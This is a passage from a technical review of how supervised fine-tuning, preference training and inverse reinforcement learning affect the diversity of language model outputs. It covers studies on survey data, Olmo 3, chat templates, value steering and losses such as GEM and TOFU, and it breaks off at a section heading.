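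A model can have a ratio of 1 and still give wrong answers, so the researchers also measured the total variation distance between the models' answers and people's. The median distance was 0.32 to 0.76 before training and 0.06 to 0.11 after training on the largest datasets, so the models learned the distribution of answers as well as its spread. Median ratios were also close to 1 (1.01 to 1.08) for respondents whose answers the researchers had left out of training.

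The survey results are strong evidence that SFT can reproduce human diversity when it has plenty of representative data. However, the answers were single letters, and the models were tested on the same questions they were trained on. The full GSS training set contained 4.7 million answers, or about 12,500 per question. Developers rarely have close to that many human answers to one open-ended request.

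The programming experiment tested longer outputs. Its human programs came from CodeNet, a collection of contest submissions that includes about 1.8 million accepted Python programs for about 3,100 problems. Fine-tuning on the full dataset narrowed the range of the four models' median ratios from 0.74–1.64 to 0.92–1.00. Gemma 2 2B, which started nearest to the human level, hardly improved, moving from 1.04 to 0.97.

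### Narrowing on instruction data

Studies of ordinary instruction tuning reach a different conclusion. In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) fine-tuned six models on Alpaca, a set of instructions, each with one model-written answer. They measured diversity with Self-BLEU (0 to 100, where lower means more varied) and had a language model rate quality from 0 to 5.

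On short instructions, SFT raised Self-BLEU for all six models and more than tripled it for four. On story continuations, it roughly doubled the score for five. The exception was Qwen3-8B, which had already undergone alignment training and repeatedly produced step-by-step reasoning. SFT also improved the quality ratings, so some of the lost variety was probably poor or irrelevant answers.

Klypa and Cherednichenko attribute the loss of diversity to "ignorance" of rare patterns in the fine-tuning data and "forgetting" of knowledge from pretraining. Ignorance is a failure to match the demonstrators, because the model doesn't reproduce their rarer answers. Forgetting makes the model less diverse than the base model, but if the demonstrators would never give the forgotten answers, the model may still be imitating them perfectly.

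Li and colleagues explain how small datasets cause both problems. If a demonstration is "I like coffee", ordinary SFT lowers the probability of "tea", even though it is also a sensible continuation. With enough data, other demonstrations would contain "tea" and restore its probability. Without them, minimizing the loss moves all the probability to "coffee".

Raising the temperature after training does not reliably restore diversity. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) measures recall, the share of the target distribution that a model covers. It proves, in a simplified example, that recall eventually falls as the temperature rises, because unacceptable tokens also gain probability. Temperature also can't reorder the options for a single token, so if a model gives A more often than B but people prefer B, no temperature will make B the more likely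 output.

### Training losses that keep alternatives open

Li and colleagues designed Game-theoretic Entropy Maximization (GEM) to replace the usual loss. In its simplest form, training lowers only the logit of the model's most probable token at each step and stops once the demonstrated token ranks first. If the demonstrated token is "coffee", the model learns to rank "coffee" first but can still give "tea" substantial probability.

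The full version of GEM compares the demonstrations with a sharpened copy of the model's distribution, in which each probability is proportional to $q(y)^{1/\beta}$. The setting $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the KL penalty strength in RLHF. Because the sharpened copy fits the data sooner than the model itself, training pushes the model less towards overconfidence. Klypa and Cherednichenko prove that this version of GEM is equivalent to ordinary SFT on the sharpened probabilities. Li and colleagues connect GEM to minimising reverse KL with a bonus for entropy, so it is also a reverse-KL method that promotes diversity.

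Li and colleagues tested GEM on models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. With repeated sampling, Llama-3.1-8B scored 5 points higher in chat and 8 points higher in code generation when trained with GEM than with ordinary SFT. GEM often matched ordinary SFT with half as many samples. It also reduced the "alignment tax", the loss of earlier abilities during fine-tuning, by 83%.

Klypa and Cherednichenko combined GEM with focal loss, a method from computer vision that gives less weight to examples the model already predicts well. Focal loss multiplies a token's usual loss by $(1-q)^\gamma$, where $q$ is the probability the model gives that token. With $\gamma = 2$, a token with a probability of 90% counts 1% as much as usual, so rarer patterns make up more of the training signal. Their combined loss, Tempered Focal (TOFU), applies a similar weighting to GEM's updates.

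These are the results for OLMo-2-13B, which had been through only pretraining before the experiment:

| Training | Stories: Self-BLEU | Stories: quality | Instructions: Self-BLEU | Instructions: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.3 | 3.7 | 13.9 | 3.8 |
| Ordinary SFT | 24.5 | 4.8 | 45.0 | 4.3 |
| Focal loss | 15.9 | 4.7 | 29.0 | 4.2 |
| GEM | 13.2 | 4.6 | 27.0 | 4.1 |
| TOFU | 11.9 | 4.6 | 21.3 | 4.1 |
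| λ-PR | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.3 |

On stories, TOFU kept most of the quality gain from SFT and about as much lexical variety as the base model. On instructions, it recovered much but not all of the lost variety. TOFU also did best on NoveltyBench, which uses a classifier to count meaningfully different answers, so the gains weren't only in wording. A low Self-BLEU is not a sufficient goal, because the λ-PR loss (last row), which Verine and colleagues developed to improve recall, produced the most varied wording but lower quality than the untrained model.

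In mathematics, TOFU helped models solve more problems in at least one of several attempts, but sometimes made each attempt less likely to succeed. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on GSM8K, the share of problems solved at least once rose from 81.7% with ordinary SFT to 88.0% with TOFU, while the average success rate fell from 60.1% to 46.8%. Klypa and Cherednichenko describe success rates as unchanged or slightly lower, which fits most of their results but not this one.

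Chen, Liu and Meng (2026) argue in *SED-SFT* that encouraging variety everywhere harms accuracy, because many tokens in a mathematical solution have only one sensible value. Their method discourages the model from becoming certain by adding a penalty of $(q-\tfrac12)^2$ to the loss for a demonstrated token with probability $q$. It applies the penalty only where the model's few most likely tokens have an unusually low combined probability, which was about 30% of positions with the best setting.

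They fine-tuned two instruction-tuned models on 20,000 examples and then trained them with reinforcement learning on mathematics. On competition problems, SED-SFT lowered the Self-BLEU of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 43.1 to 35.6, compared with 38.5 for GEM. These are the average accuracies on eight mathematics benchmarks:

| SFT loss | Llama after SFT | Llama after reinforcement learning | Qwen after SFT | Qwen after reinforcement learning |
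|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.3 | 35.7 | 43.3 | 56.0 |
| GEM | 20.6 | 32.7 | 40.9 | 55.5 |
| DFT | 25.4 | 31.0 | 54.2 | 55.4 |
| SED-SFT | 22.0 | 37.7 | 42.3 | 57.2 |

SED-SFT gave no advantage until after reinforcement learning, which needs varied attempts to learn from. The gains of 2.1 and 1.2 points are small and depend on the settings. Applying the penalty to about 20% or 50% of positions instead of 30% almost eliminated SED-SFT's advantage over ordinary SFT on Llama. GEM's poor results show that more diversity before reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee better results after it.

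DFT, which weights each token by the model's confidence in it, showed the opposite pattern. It performed best right after SFT but had a Self-BLEU of 51.3 and improved least during reinforcement learning. Verine and colleagues show that several older variants of the SFT loss also favour quality over coverage. One, GOLD, multiplies each token's loss by the square root of its current probability, so common answers get more weight as they become more likely.

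The A/B example shows how these changes affect the target of training. This table gives the share of A that each loss would produce with unlimited demonstrations split 60/40, using illustrative settings of $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 2$:

| Loss | Share of A |
|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 60% |
| SED-SFT penalty, applied everywhere | 57% |
| GEM | 55% |
| Focal loss | 54% |
| TOFU | 53% |
| GOLD | 69% |

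With unlimited data, the losses that encourage diversity would thus make a model slightly more varied than its demonstrators. With a small dataset, this error can be useful because it counteracts the model's tendency to concentrate on the few answers in the data. SED-SFT's selective rule would not change the 60/40 split if it were based on the two most likely tokens, since A and B together have all the probability.

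### Whether the two sets of findings conflict

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of baseline. A model can become less diverse than its starting point while moving closer to the human level, as Qwen3.5-2B did in the programming experiment. Klypa and Cherednichenko compare fine-tuned models with their starting points, which gives good evidence that SFT narrows outputs. This comparison can't show that the models became less diverse than their demonstrator, because Alpaca contains only one answer per instruction and so doesn't show how varied the demonstrator's answers would have been.

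The baseline doesn't fully explain the loss of diversity, because SFT can also produce less diverse outputs than humans do. This happened with Qwen3.5-2B on the GSS when it had too few answers to learn from. It also happened with the model that imitated teachers' essay comments, which used a smaller and more repetitive vocabulary than the teachers. The survey results show that the loss isn't inherent to SFT in general, although Klypa and Cherednichenko call it an inherent characteristic of the standard SFT pipeline. Their description may fit a pipeline with one demonstration per prompt.

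The choice of loss should therefore depend on how many representative answers the training data has for each prompt. Ordinary SFT already comes close to the human distribution when it has thousands of them, and a loss that favours diversity could make the outputs more varied than people's answers. When there is only one answer per prompt, GEM or TOFU may come closer to the variety people would show, but the existing tests can't confirm this because they lack a human baseline. A direct test would collect many human answers to each of a set of open-ended prompts, train models with each loss on small and large samples of those answers, and compare the models' outputs with people's answers to prompts not used in training.

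## How the choice of demonstrations changes the result

Training on many human answers can make a model's survey responses as varied as people's, but developers often use demonstrations written by other language models. The diversity of the trained model's output then depends on which models wrote the demonstrations, how the developers selected them and how they formatted them.

### Three branches of Olmo 3

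Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 Olmo 3 models, each with 7 billion parameters. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, ranging from mathematics and programming to summaries, stories and contested questions of value.

All the models were trained from the same base model. In the Think branch, SFT used about 2.3 million examples of step-by-step reasoning written by two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO came next, followed by reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The Instruct branch went through the same three stages, but its SFT data contained no step-by-step reasoning and came from several sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. The six models in the RL-Zero branch received only reinforcement learning.

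This table shows the average change in semantic diversity (embedding distance) at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's level:

| Branch | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

In the Think branch, learning from demonstrations did not preserve the base model's diversity, since nearly all the loss occurred before preference training began. The Instruct results show that preference training can also remove a good deal of diversity when some remains.

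### Why two teachers may narrow the answers

SFT pulls a model towards the combined distribution of its teachers' answers. Suppose $k$ teachers contribute equally, each has a collision probability of $c$, and no two ever give the same answer. The combined data then has a collision probability of $c/k$. Two such teachers with an effective number of 1.5 answers each would together supply 3. If they gave the same answers in the same proportions, they would supply only 1.5, however many examples they wrote.

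Karouzos and colleagues suspect that something like this happened with Think, because its two teachers have related training histories. By the end of training, Think had lost 78% of the base model's diversity on PRISM, a set of conversations that includes contested topics. Karouzos and colleagues advise developers who value diversity to use demonstrations from several models that were trained differently.

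The evidence for this advice is incomplete. The study did not measure how varied the teachers' answers were, so it can't show whether Think matched a narrow source or became narrower than its source. The three GPT models named as sources for Instruct all come from OpenAI, so they may not be much more varied than Think's two teachers.

The benefit of the Instruct data also varied greatly between tasks. After SFT, Instruct had lost 10% of the base model's diversity on algebra problems, compared with 63% for Think. On stories the losses were closer, at 49% and 56%. The paper describes Think's loss as larger on all 15 tasks, but its figures show two exceptions. Instruct lost more on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users (61% against 52%), and on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions that a program can check (51% against 45%).

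Some of the variety that Instruct kept may have come from bad answers. On news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, its SFT model lost only 20% of the base model's diversity, but a language-model judge rated its summaries better than the reference summaries 20% of the time, compared with 48% for the base model. DPO raised the SFT model's rate to 95% and removed another 53 percentage points of diversity.

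### Lost errors and narrower correct answers

A base model's answers differ partly because many of them are wrong. For tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured diversity among all 16 answers and again among only the correct ones, using prompts with at least two correct answers. These are the results for GSM8K:

| Model | Correct answers | Diversity, all answers | Diversity, correct answers |
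|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 52% | 0.172 | 0.135 |
| Final Instruct | 80% | 0.078 | 0.074 |
| Final Think | 93% | 0.051 | 0.050 |

Between the base model and Think, diversity fell by 0.121 among all answers and by 0.085 among correct ones. By this calculation, about 70% of the loss came from correct answers becoming less varied, and the rest came from removing errors.

The paper puts the share due to narrowing at 83% on IFEval, 57–64% in mathematics, 38% on the programming set MBPP and under 10% on HumanEval. These estimates don't all match its published scores for the final models, which give about 65% for Think on MBPP. The contrast between IFEval and HumanEval is clear in both sets of figures, but the values between them are less certain. The comparison also favours problems that are easier for the base model, because that model seldom solves a hard one twice in 16 attempts.

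Variety among correct answers helps when a user takes the most common of several answers, since independent errors tend to cancel. Voting over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 56% to 80%. Think gained only 0.4 points, though at 93% it had little room to improve. A fairer comparison is between two models that were both right about 49% of the time on algebra problems. Voting added 15 points for an RL-Zero model trained on mathematics and 7 points for Think with its reasoning switched off. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were about twice as diverse.

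### What direct reinforcement learning preserved

The RL-Zero models were about as diverse as the base model in creative writing, but the judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time, compared with 97% for the final Think and Instruct models. None of the RL-Zero rewards concerned stories, so training may have left these models' storytelling mostly unchanged.

Even in mathematics, these models stayed close to their starting point. They answered 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems correctly on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model. Their average of 93% is therefore weak evidence about how much diversity direct reinforcement learning would preserve in an assistant as capable as Think or Instruct.

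Where the training improved answers, it sometimes made them less diverse. The RL-Zero model with the most general rewards won about three quarters of its comparisons with the base model on the Alpaca instructions, but its answers had half the base model's semantic diversity. Another RL-Zero model, which had longer training on programming, improved its first-attempt success on HumanEval from 1.6% to 66.5%. Its overall diversity rose slightly, from 0.411 to 0.439, but the diversity of its correct programs fell from 0.123 to 0.071.

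### Whether the data caused the difference

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the composition of the training data determines when diversity falls. Their comparison is consistent with this, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT model rather than from the base model. Along the Instruct branch, diversity fell to 38% of the base level after Think's SFT, rose to 62% after Instruct's SFT, then fell to 39% after DPO and 34% after reinforcement learning.

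The second round of SFT recovered about 40% of the lost diversity. Imitation can therefore restore diversity as well as remove it, but we can't tell from this result how training the base model directly on the Instruct data would have affected its diversity. The researchers acknowledge that the recovery also reflects the effects of retraining a collapsed model.

The two sets of SFT data come from different teachers, and the Instruct data also includes examples of calling software functions and omits the reasoning traces. Any of these differences could have affected diversity. A cleaner experiment would start from one base model, keep the prompts fixed and change only the source of the answers.

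The difference at the DPO stage also has two possible explanations. DPO removed about a tenth of the diversity Think still had, but more than a third of what Instruct had. The researchers argue that DPO has little effect on a collapsed model because the preferred and rejected answers are both close to what the model already produces. But the difference could also come from Instruct's preference data, which added multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model.

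If the data does determine the timing, that timing matters less to someone who uses only the finished model. The two branches ended within four percentage points of each other, and Think, which had two teachers, was slightly more diverse than Instruct on 11 of the 15 tasks.

Another possible cause is that Think reasons before it answers. To test this, the researchers inserted an empty reasoning section so that the model would answer at once. They report that diversity did not recover on any task, and conclude that the collapse is in the model's weights. Their scores support this for most tasks but not for summaries, where diversity rose from 0.161 to 0.323 on Reddit posts and from 0.091 to 0.220 on CNN and Daily Mail articles. The summaries also became much worse. Their win rate against the reference fell from 38% to 13% on Reddit posts and from 98% to 50% on news, so the extra variety may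 have had little value.

Sampling every model at temperature 0.6 could also have exaggerated the differences. Suppose a base model splits evenly between two answers and a trained model splits 90/10. At temperature 1, the trained model has 61% of the base model's effective number of answers. At 0.6, the base model's split stays even but the trained model's becomes 97.5/2.5, and the figure drops to 53%. The researchers tried other settings only on the base model, so they did not test whether the trained models would regain more variety at temperature 1.

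### Selecting model outputs with a reward

Developers can also make demonstrations by sampling a model's own outputs and keeping the good ones, as OpenAI did for text-davinci-002. *SuperHF* (Mukobi et al., 2023) turns this idea into a training method, proposed as a simpler and more stable alternative to PPO. The method samples a batch of outputs, filters them with a reward model, trains on the selected outputs with a supervised loss and a KL penalty, and repeats. Because a reward model selects the outputs, the training data can reflect preferences even though the loss is supervised.

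The effect on diversity depends on the selection rule. If developers keep every output above a quality threshold, the answers that pass stay in their original proportions. If they keep only the best of $n$ samples, small differences in reward can dominate. Suppose a model gives answer A 20% of the time and B 80%, and the reward model scores A slightly higher. The share of A among the selected demonstrations is

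$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^n$$

which is 59% for four samples and 97% for 16. SFT would then reproduce the 97% share faithfully, because selection has already removed most of the variety from its target.

Training on model outputs can reduce diversity even without a reward. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), whom Karouzos and colleagues cite, found that rare content gradually disappears when models learn from text generated by earlier models. Chance alone can produce this, for the same reason that counting ten demonstrations overstated the collision probability on average. If each new model learns by counting $n$ answers from the previous one, the expected collision probability after $t$ rounds satisfies

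$$1 - \mathbb{E}[C_t] = (1 - C_0)\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^t$$

When each model learns from 100 answers sampled from the previous one, and the first model splits 60/40 between two answers, the chance that two sampled answers match rises on average from 0.52 to 0.57 after ten rounds and to 0.82 after a hundred. This happens even if neither answer is better. If an answer is missing from one round's sample, the next model has no example of it to learn from.

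### Chat templates

SFT examples are usually formatted as conversations using a chat template, in which special markers separate the user's message from the assistant's reply. A model can learn to associate the narrow style of its demonstrations with these markers, so that the template triggers that style even when the request is open-ended.

Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, compared the full template with a plain instruction on five instruction-tuned models and nine tasks. They changed only the format of the prompt, keeping each model's weights and sampling settings the same. The plain instruction gave more diverse answers in 41 of the 45 comparisons. These are the semantic diversity scores for two sets of story prompts:

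| Model | WritingPrompts, template | WritingPrompts, plain | ROCStory, template | ROCStory, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.37 |

The Tulu model had undergone SFT but no preference training, so the effect doesn't depend on RLHF or DPO. In another test, the researchers asked for a random piece of news 1,024 times. With the template, most of the stories were about science, while the plain instruction also produced many about sport, health and politics.

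To find out which part of the template mattered, Yun and colleagues replaced its special markers with meaningless ones in one version and kept only the words "user" and "assistant" in another. Both changes increased diversity somewhat, but less than the plain instruction did. The researchers also found that the template lowered token entropy early in the answer, which suggests that it fixes the answer's direction sooner.

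The diversity scores don't measure whether the additional variety is useful, since a model without its usual format may also produce off-task responses. The researchers fine-tuned one model with several formats and found that using the same format in training and use was important for GSM8K and IFEval but made little difference on tests of factual knowledge. Removing the template is therefore an easy way to get more varied stories, but it risks worse results in mathematics.

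Templates also complicate comparisons with base models, which people usually prompt with plain text. If a study uses a template only for the trained model, part of the measured loss of diversity may come from the prompt. The reasoning test on Olmo 3 doesn't rule this out, because it removed the reasoning but kept the conversational format.

### Training towards one side of a disagreement

Developers can also deliberately narrow the views a model expresses by using demonstrations that all show the same point of view. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) studied whether a model trained this way can still express the opposite view when a user asks for it. They distinguish default collapse, in which one view dominates when the prompt doesn't specify any, from a loss of steerability, in which the model fails to adopt another view on request.

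Their main dataset contains 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. Each has two reasonable options, one for each side of a cultural value, such as individualism versus collectivism. For each of six values, they trained separate copies of a model towards each side and tested them on new questions. They used SFT on Llama-3.1, Gemma-4 and GPT-4.1 mini, RLHF on Llama-3.1 and DPO on GPT-4.1 mini.

Each method started from the original model, so DPO and RLHF did not inherit changes from the study's SFT runs. This avoids a problem with most comparisons of SFT and preference training. However, GPT-4.1 mini was already a finished assistant rather than a model fresh from pretraining.

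SFT on Llama-3.1 produced complete default collapse. Before training, the model was evenly balanced between the two sides on average. After three passes over the training data, it chose the trained side on 100% of new questions. SFT should do this when every demonstration supports one side, but the rapid loss of steerability was less expected. Before training, the model could follow instructions to take either side on 88% of questions. This dropped to 27% after 48 updates and to 0.9% by the end.

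The loss was much smaller when the model answered in its own words. A language-model judge rated each answer from 1 to 7, where 4 was neutral and 7 fully matched the requested side. When the researchers asked for the side opposed to training, the average rating fell from 6.28 to 5.12, so the model still leaned towards the requested view. The multiple-choice result therefore overstates how much the model had lost its ability to argue for that view.

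Preference training produced similar effects. With DPO, default collapse was almost complete at every penalty strength $\beta$, but steerability, the model's ability to change sides, stayed above 80% with a strong penalty ($\beta = 2$) and fell below 25% with a weak one ($\beta = 0.05$). (The paper uses the inverse of $\beta$; the values here follow the usual definition.)

For RLHF, Dierking and colleagues also varied how much the preference labels agreed. At $\beta = 0.001$, the model chose the trained side by default on 92% of questions when all the labels favoured that side, and on 93% when only three quarters did. These results are so close because the reward models scored the majority side higher on nearly all new questions, even with a quarter of the labels against it. With a 55/45 split in the labels, the model still chose the majority side 70% of the time.

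To counter default collapse, the researchers added a penalty for departing from a chosen mix of views. If $p$ is the share of each view under ordinary RLHF and $q$ is the target share, the new optimal share is proportional to

$$p^{1-\alpha} q^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \beta}$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight on the new penalty. In the earlier example, RLHF gives answer A 98.3% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$, although only 60% of people prefer it. With a 60/40 target, A's share falls to 90% at $\lambda = 0.1$ and to 68% at $\lambda = 1$. Preliminary tests on two pairs of cultural values moved the mix of views closer to the target on one value while training rewarded a particular side of the other.

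Further SFT on different demonstrations made the collapsed Llama models steerable again but did not restore a balanced default. The new demonstrations were questions that described one side and asked which option matched it. Before this training, the models could identify the matching option for both sides on only 11% of questions, down from 76% originally. Afterwards, they could do so on 94% and followed instructions to take either side on 95%, but they still chose the originally trained side by default on 90%. The new questions were worded much like the steering instructions, so some of the recovery may come from practice with that wording.

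A second experiment used political survey questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans mostly disagree. SFT towards one group again produced default collapse, with 93% of answers taking that group's side. Steerability fell less, from 46% to 31%, and the models' recognition of each group's position improved from 13% to 33%. A failure to recognise the other side therefore can't explain the loss of steerability here.

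## What inverse reinforcement learning optimises

With enough data, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) reproduces the spread of answers in its demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which trains the model on a reward inferred from the demonstrations, also recovers the demonstrators' distribution in its ideal form. A version that fits the reward only once takes less compute, but it can turn a 60/40 split among demonstrators into 98/2 in the model's answers, as a reward learned from preferences does.

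### Writing as a series of decisions

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state and takes an action, which leads to a new state. Sun and van der Schaar apply this framework to text. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the same text with that token added. The reward usually comes only at the end, when there is a complete response to judge. Demonstrations show which token the demonstrator chose in each state but contain no rewards.

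In these terms, SFT is behaviour cloning, the supervised learning of the demonstrator's action in each state. It trains the model only in states the demonstrator reached, so the model's errors can build up. Sun and van der Schaar cite a 2011 result by Ross and colleagues that if a cloned policy errs at a rate $\epsilon$ in the demonstrator's states, its expected number of mistakes over $T$ steps can grow in proportion to $T^2\epsilon$. Training in the states the policy itself reaches reduces this to $T\epsilon$, but it requires an expert who can give the right action in those states.

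IRL has no such expert, but its learned reward can score text that the model wrote. This text is easy to produce because adding a token requires neither a person nor a simulator. Many IRL methods then compare occupancy measures, which describe how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. For text, matching the demonstrator's occupancy measure means matching the demonstrator's distribution of responses.

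### Maximum-entropy IRL

Many rewards can explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything makes every response optimal, including the demonstrations. Maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, narrows the choice by assuming that demonstrators favour high-reward responses but otherwise vary their choices as much as possible. For complete responses to one prompt, with $p$ as the demonstrators' distribution and $q$ as the model's, the objective is

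$$\max_r \left[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[r(y)] - \max_q\left(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[r(y)] + H(q)\right)\right]$$

One can solve it in three steps:

1. For the current reward, find the model with the highest sum of expected reward and entropy. This model gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{r(y)}$.
2. Raise the reward of responses that the demonstrators give more often than this model does, and lower the reward of those they give less often.
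3. Repeat until the model and the demonstrators give each response equally often.

If 60% of demonstrators answer A and 40% answer B, equal rewards produce an even split, so training raises A's reward relative to B's until the gap reaches $\log 1.5$, or about 0.41. The model then gives A 60% of the time.

Substituting the solution from the first step into the objective gives $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[\log q_r(y)]$, where $q_r$ is the best model for reward $r$. This is the average log-probability of the demonstrations, which SFT also maximises. Maximum-entropy IRL and SFT are therefore the same optimisation problem when the reward can take any value for any response. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, prove a similar result for general sequential problems. They show that, with unrestricted rewards, IRL produces a policy with exactly the demonstrator's occupancy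 measure.

Ho and Ermon also explain that this exact match is undesirable with little data, because a small set of demonstrations omits most of what a demonstrator might do, and a policy that matched it exactly would never do anything it omits. Practical methods therefore restrict the reward or penalise some rewards more than others. The policy then minimises a distance between the two occupancy measures, minus an entropy bonus, and the penalty determines which distance it minimises.

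### Adversarial imitation

Ho and Ermon's method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), uses a penalty that turns the reward into the output of a classifier, or discriminator. Training repeats three steps:

1. Sample responses from the current model.
2. Update the discriminator to distinguish these responses from demonstrations.
3. Update the model slightly, so that the discriminator mistakes more of its responses for demonstrations.

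Let $D(y)$ be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that response $y$ is a demonstration. (Ho and Ermon use the opposite labels, with a high value for the model's output.) If it sees equal numbers of both, the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(y) = \frac{p(y)}{p(y)+q(y)}$$

Sun and van der Schaar use the reward $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which at this optimum equals $\log(p(y)/q(y))$. The demonstrators' probabilities are unknown, but the discriminator can estimate this ratio from samples alone.

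For a model that gives A and B equally often, the best discriminator $D$ gives A a value of 0.545 and B 0.444. The rewards are then 0.18 and −0.22, which push the model towards A. Once the model gives A 60% of the time, $D$ is 0.5 for both answers, so both rewards are zero and no longer push the model towards A.

GAIL itself uses the reward $-\log(1-D)$ and minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the sum of the KL divergences from the model and the demonstrator to their average. It can also include an entropy bonus, which makes its target slightly more varied than the demonstrators. With a weight of 0.1 on the bonus, A's ideal share falls from 60% to 58%. Ho and Ermon used the bonus in only one of their nine simulated control tasks.

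A perfectly trained GAIL discriminator outputs one half for every response, so developers can't use it to judge which responses are better. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) does not fully classify GAIL as IRL because GAIL doesn't recover a reward function.

### Inverse soft Q-learning

Training two networks against each other is often unstable. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, replaced the contest with a search for a single function. This soft Q-function, $Q(s,a)$, is the total reward to expect after adding token $a$ to text $s$, including a bonus for varied choices later on. The value of the text before the choice is $V(s) = \log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$. If $s'$ is the text with the new token added, $Q$ determines both the policy and the reward:

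$$\pi(a|s) = e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}, \qquad r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')$$

The discount factor $\gamma \le 1$ reduces the weight of later rewards. Each reward corresponds to exactly one Q-function, so there is no need to train a reward and a policy separately.

A language model already produces a number for every possible next token, its logits. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat these logits as Q-values. Their version of the method, which they call IQLearn, minimises

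$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \text{demos}}\left[\lambda\left(V(s) + \log\pi(a|s) - \gamma V(s')\right)^2 - \log\pi(a|s)\right]$$

The last term is the SFT loss, so setting $\lambda = 0$ recovers SFT. The squared term is a temporal-difference penalty, which compares the values of successive states. Since $\log\pi(a|s)$ equals $Q(s,a)-V(s)$, the bracketed expression is the reward implied by the model's logits, so the penalty discourages extreme rewards.

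The penalty is zero when a token's log-probability equals $\gamma V(s') - V(s)$, roughly the change in value from adding the token. The update for each token therefore depends on the model's estimate of the value of the text that follows, whereas SFT fits each token given only the text before it. The loss uses only demonstrations, so training doesn't require the model to generate text. Wulfmeier and colleagues also describe an online version that adds the model's own samples.

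The penalty also slightly shifts the distribution that minimises the loss. Suppose A and B are single tokens that end the response, and the value after the end is zero, as in Wulfmeier and colleagues' implementation. With unlimited demonstrations split 60/40 between A and B, the loss is lowest when the model gives A 58% of the time at $\lambda = 0.1$ and 55% at $\lambda = 0.5$. IQLearn resembles GEM and focal loss in this respect.

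### Covering the outputs or seeking peaks

Sun and van der Schaar infer that SFT, which minimises forward KL divergence, covers everything the demonstrator does, while adversarial training, which minimises reverse KL, concentrates on the most likely responses. In their view, broad coverage works well when acceptable responses are similar, but less well when responses vary widely.

This inference holds only if the model can't represent the target or training doesn't reach it, because the two divergences have the same ideal optimum. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019) point out in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* that behaviour cloning and adversarial IRL both recover the expert's policy exactly at optimality. In the A/B example, both would produce the 60/40 split.

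The standard example of a model that can't represent its target comes from driving. In *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) consider demonstrators who steer left or right around an obstacle, and a policy that must be a single bell curve of fixed width. As with the speech lengths, minimising the forward KL centres the curve in the middle, where the car hits the obstacle, while minimising the reverse KL centres it on one side, where the car passes safely. Ke and colleagues argue that learning one of the demonstrators' solutions is enough for many such tasks. A language model is flexible enough to learn both solutions without averaging them into a bad one.

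Imperfect training is the more likely source of a difference in language models. Suppose a model has drifted to answering A 99.9% of the time. The average SFT update pushes A's logit down with a strength of 0.399, because 40% of the demonstrations still show B. Under the reverse KL, the average push is 0.0065, about 60 times weaker. The reward for B is very high, but the model receives it only when it produces B, which happens once in a thousand samples. Both objectives would eventually restore an answer that the model has nearly lost, but reverse-KL training would take much longer.

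Ghasemipour and colleagues also tested two explanations for why adversarial IRL does better than behaviour cloning on simulated control tasks with few demonstrations. It might do better because it seeks peaks or because it matches the states the expert visits. They concluded that matching the states contributed most. They also built an adversarial method that minimises the forward KL, so developers can use IRL without seeking peaks.

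GAIL is harder to classify. Ke and colleagues describe its Jensen–Shannon divergence as mode-covering, whereas Ghasemipour and colleagues describe it as more mode-seeking than the forward KL. The two descriptions are compatible if the divergence's behaviour falls between that of the forward KL and that of the reverse KL.

These papers use "reverse KL" for two different divergences. Sun and van der Schaar, like Ghasemipour and colleagues, use it for the divergence from the model to the demonstrator. Wulfmeier and colleagues use it for the divergence from the demonstrator to the model, which contains the SFT loss and which the other two papers call forward KL. The formulas can also be confusing because both groups define reverse KL with the function $-\log u$, but $u$ is the demonstrator's probability divided by the model's in one case and the inverse in the other. Readers can reliably tell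 the two divergences apart by checking whether the average is over the model's outputs or the demonstrator's.

### A reward fitted once

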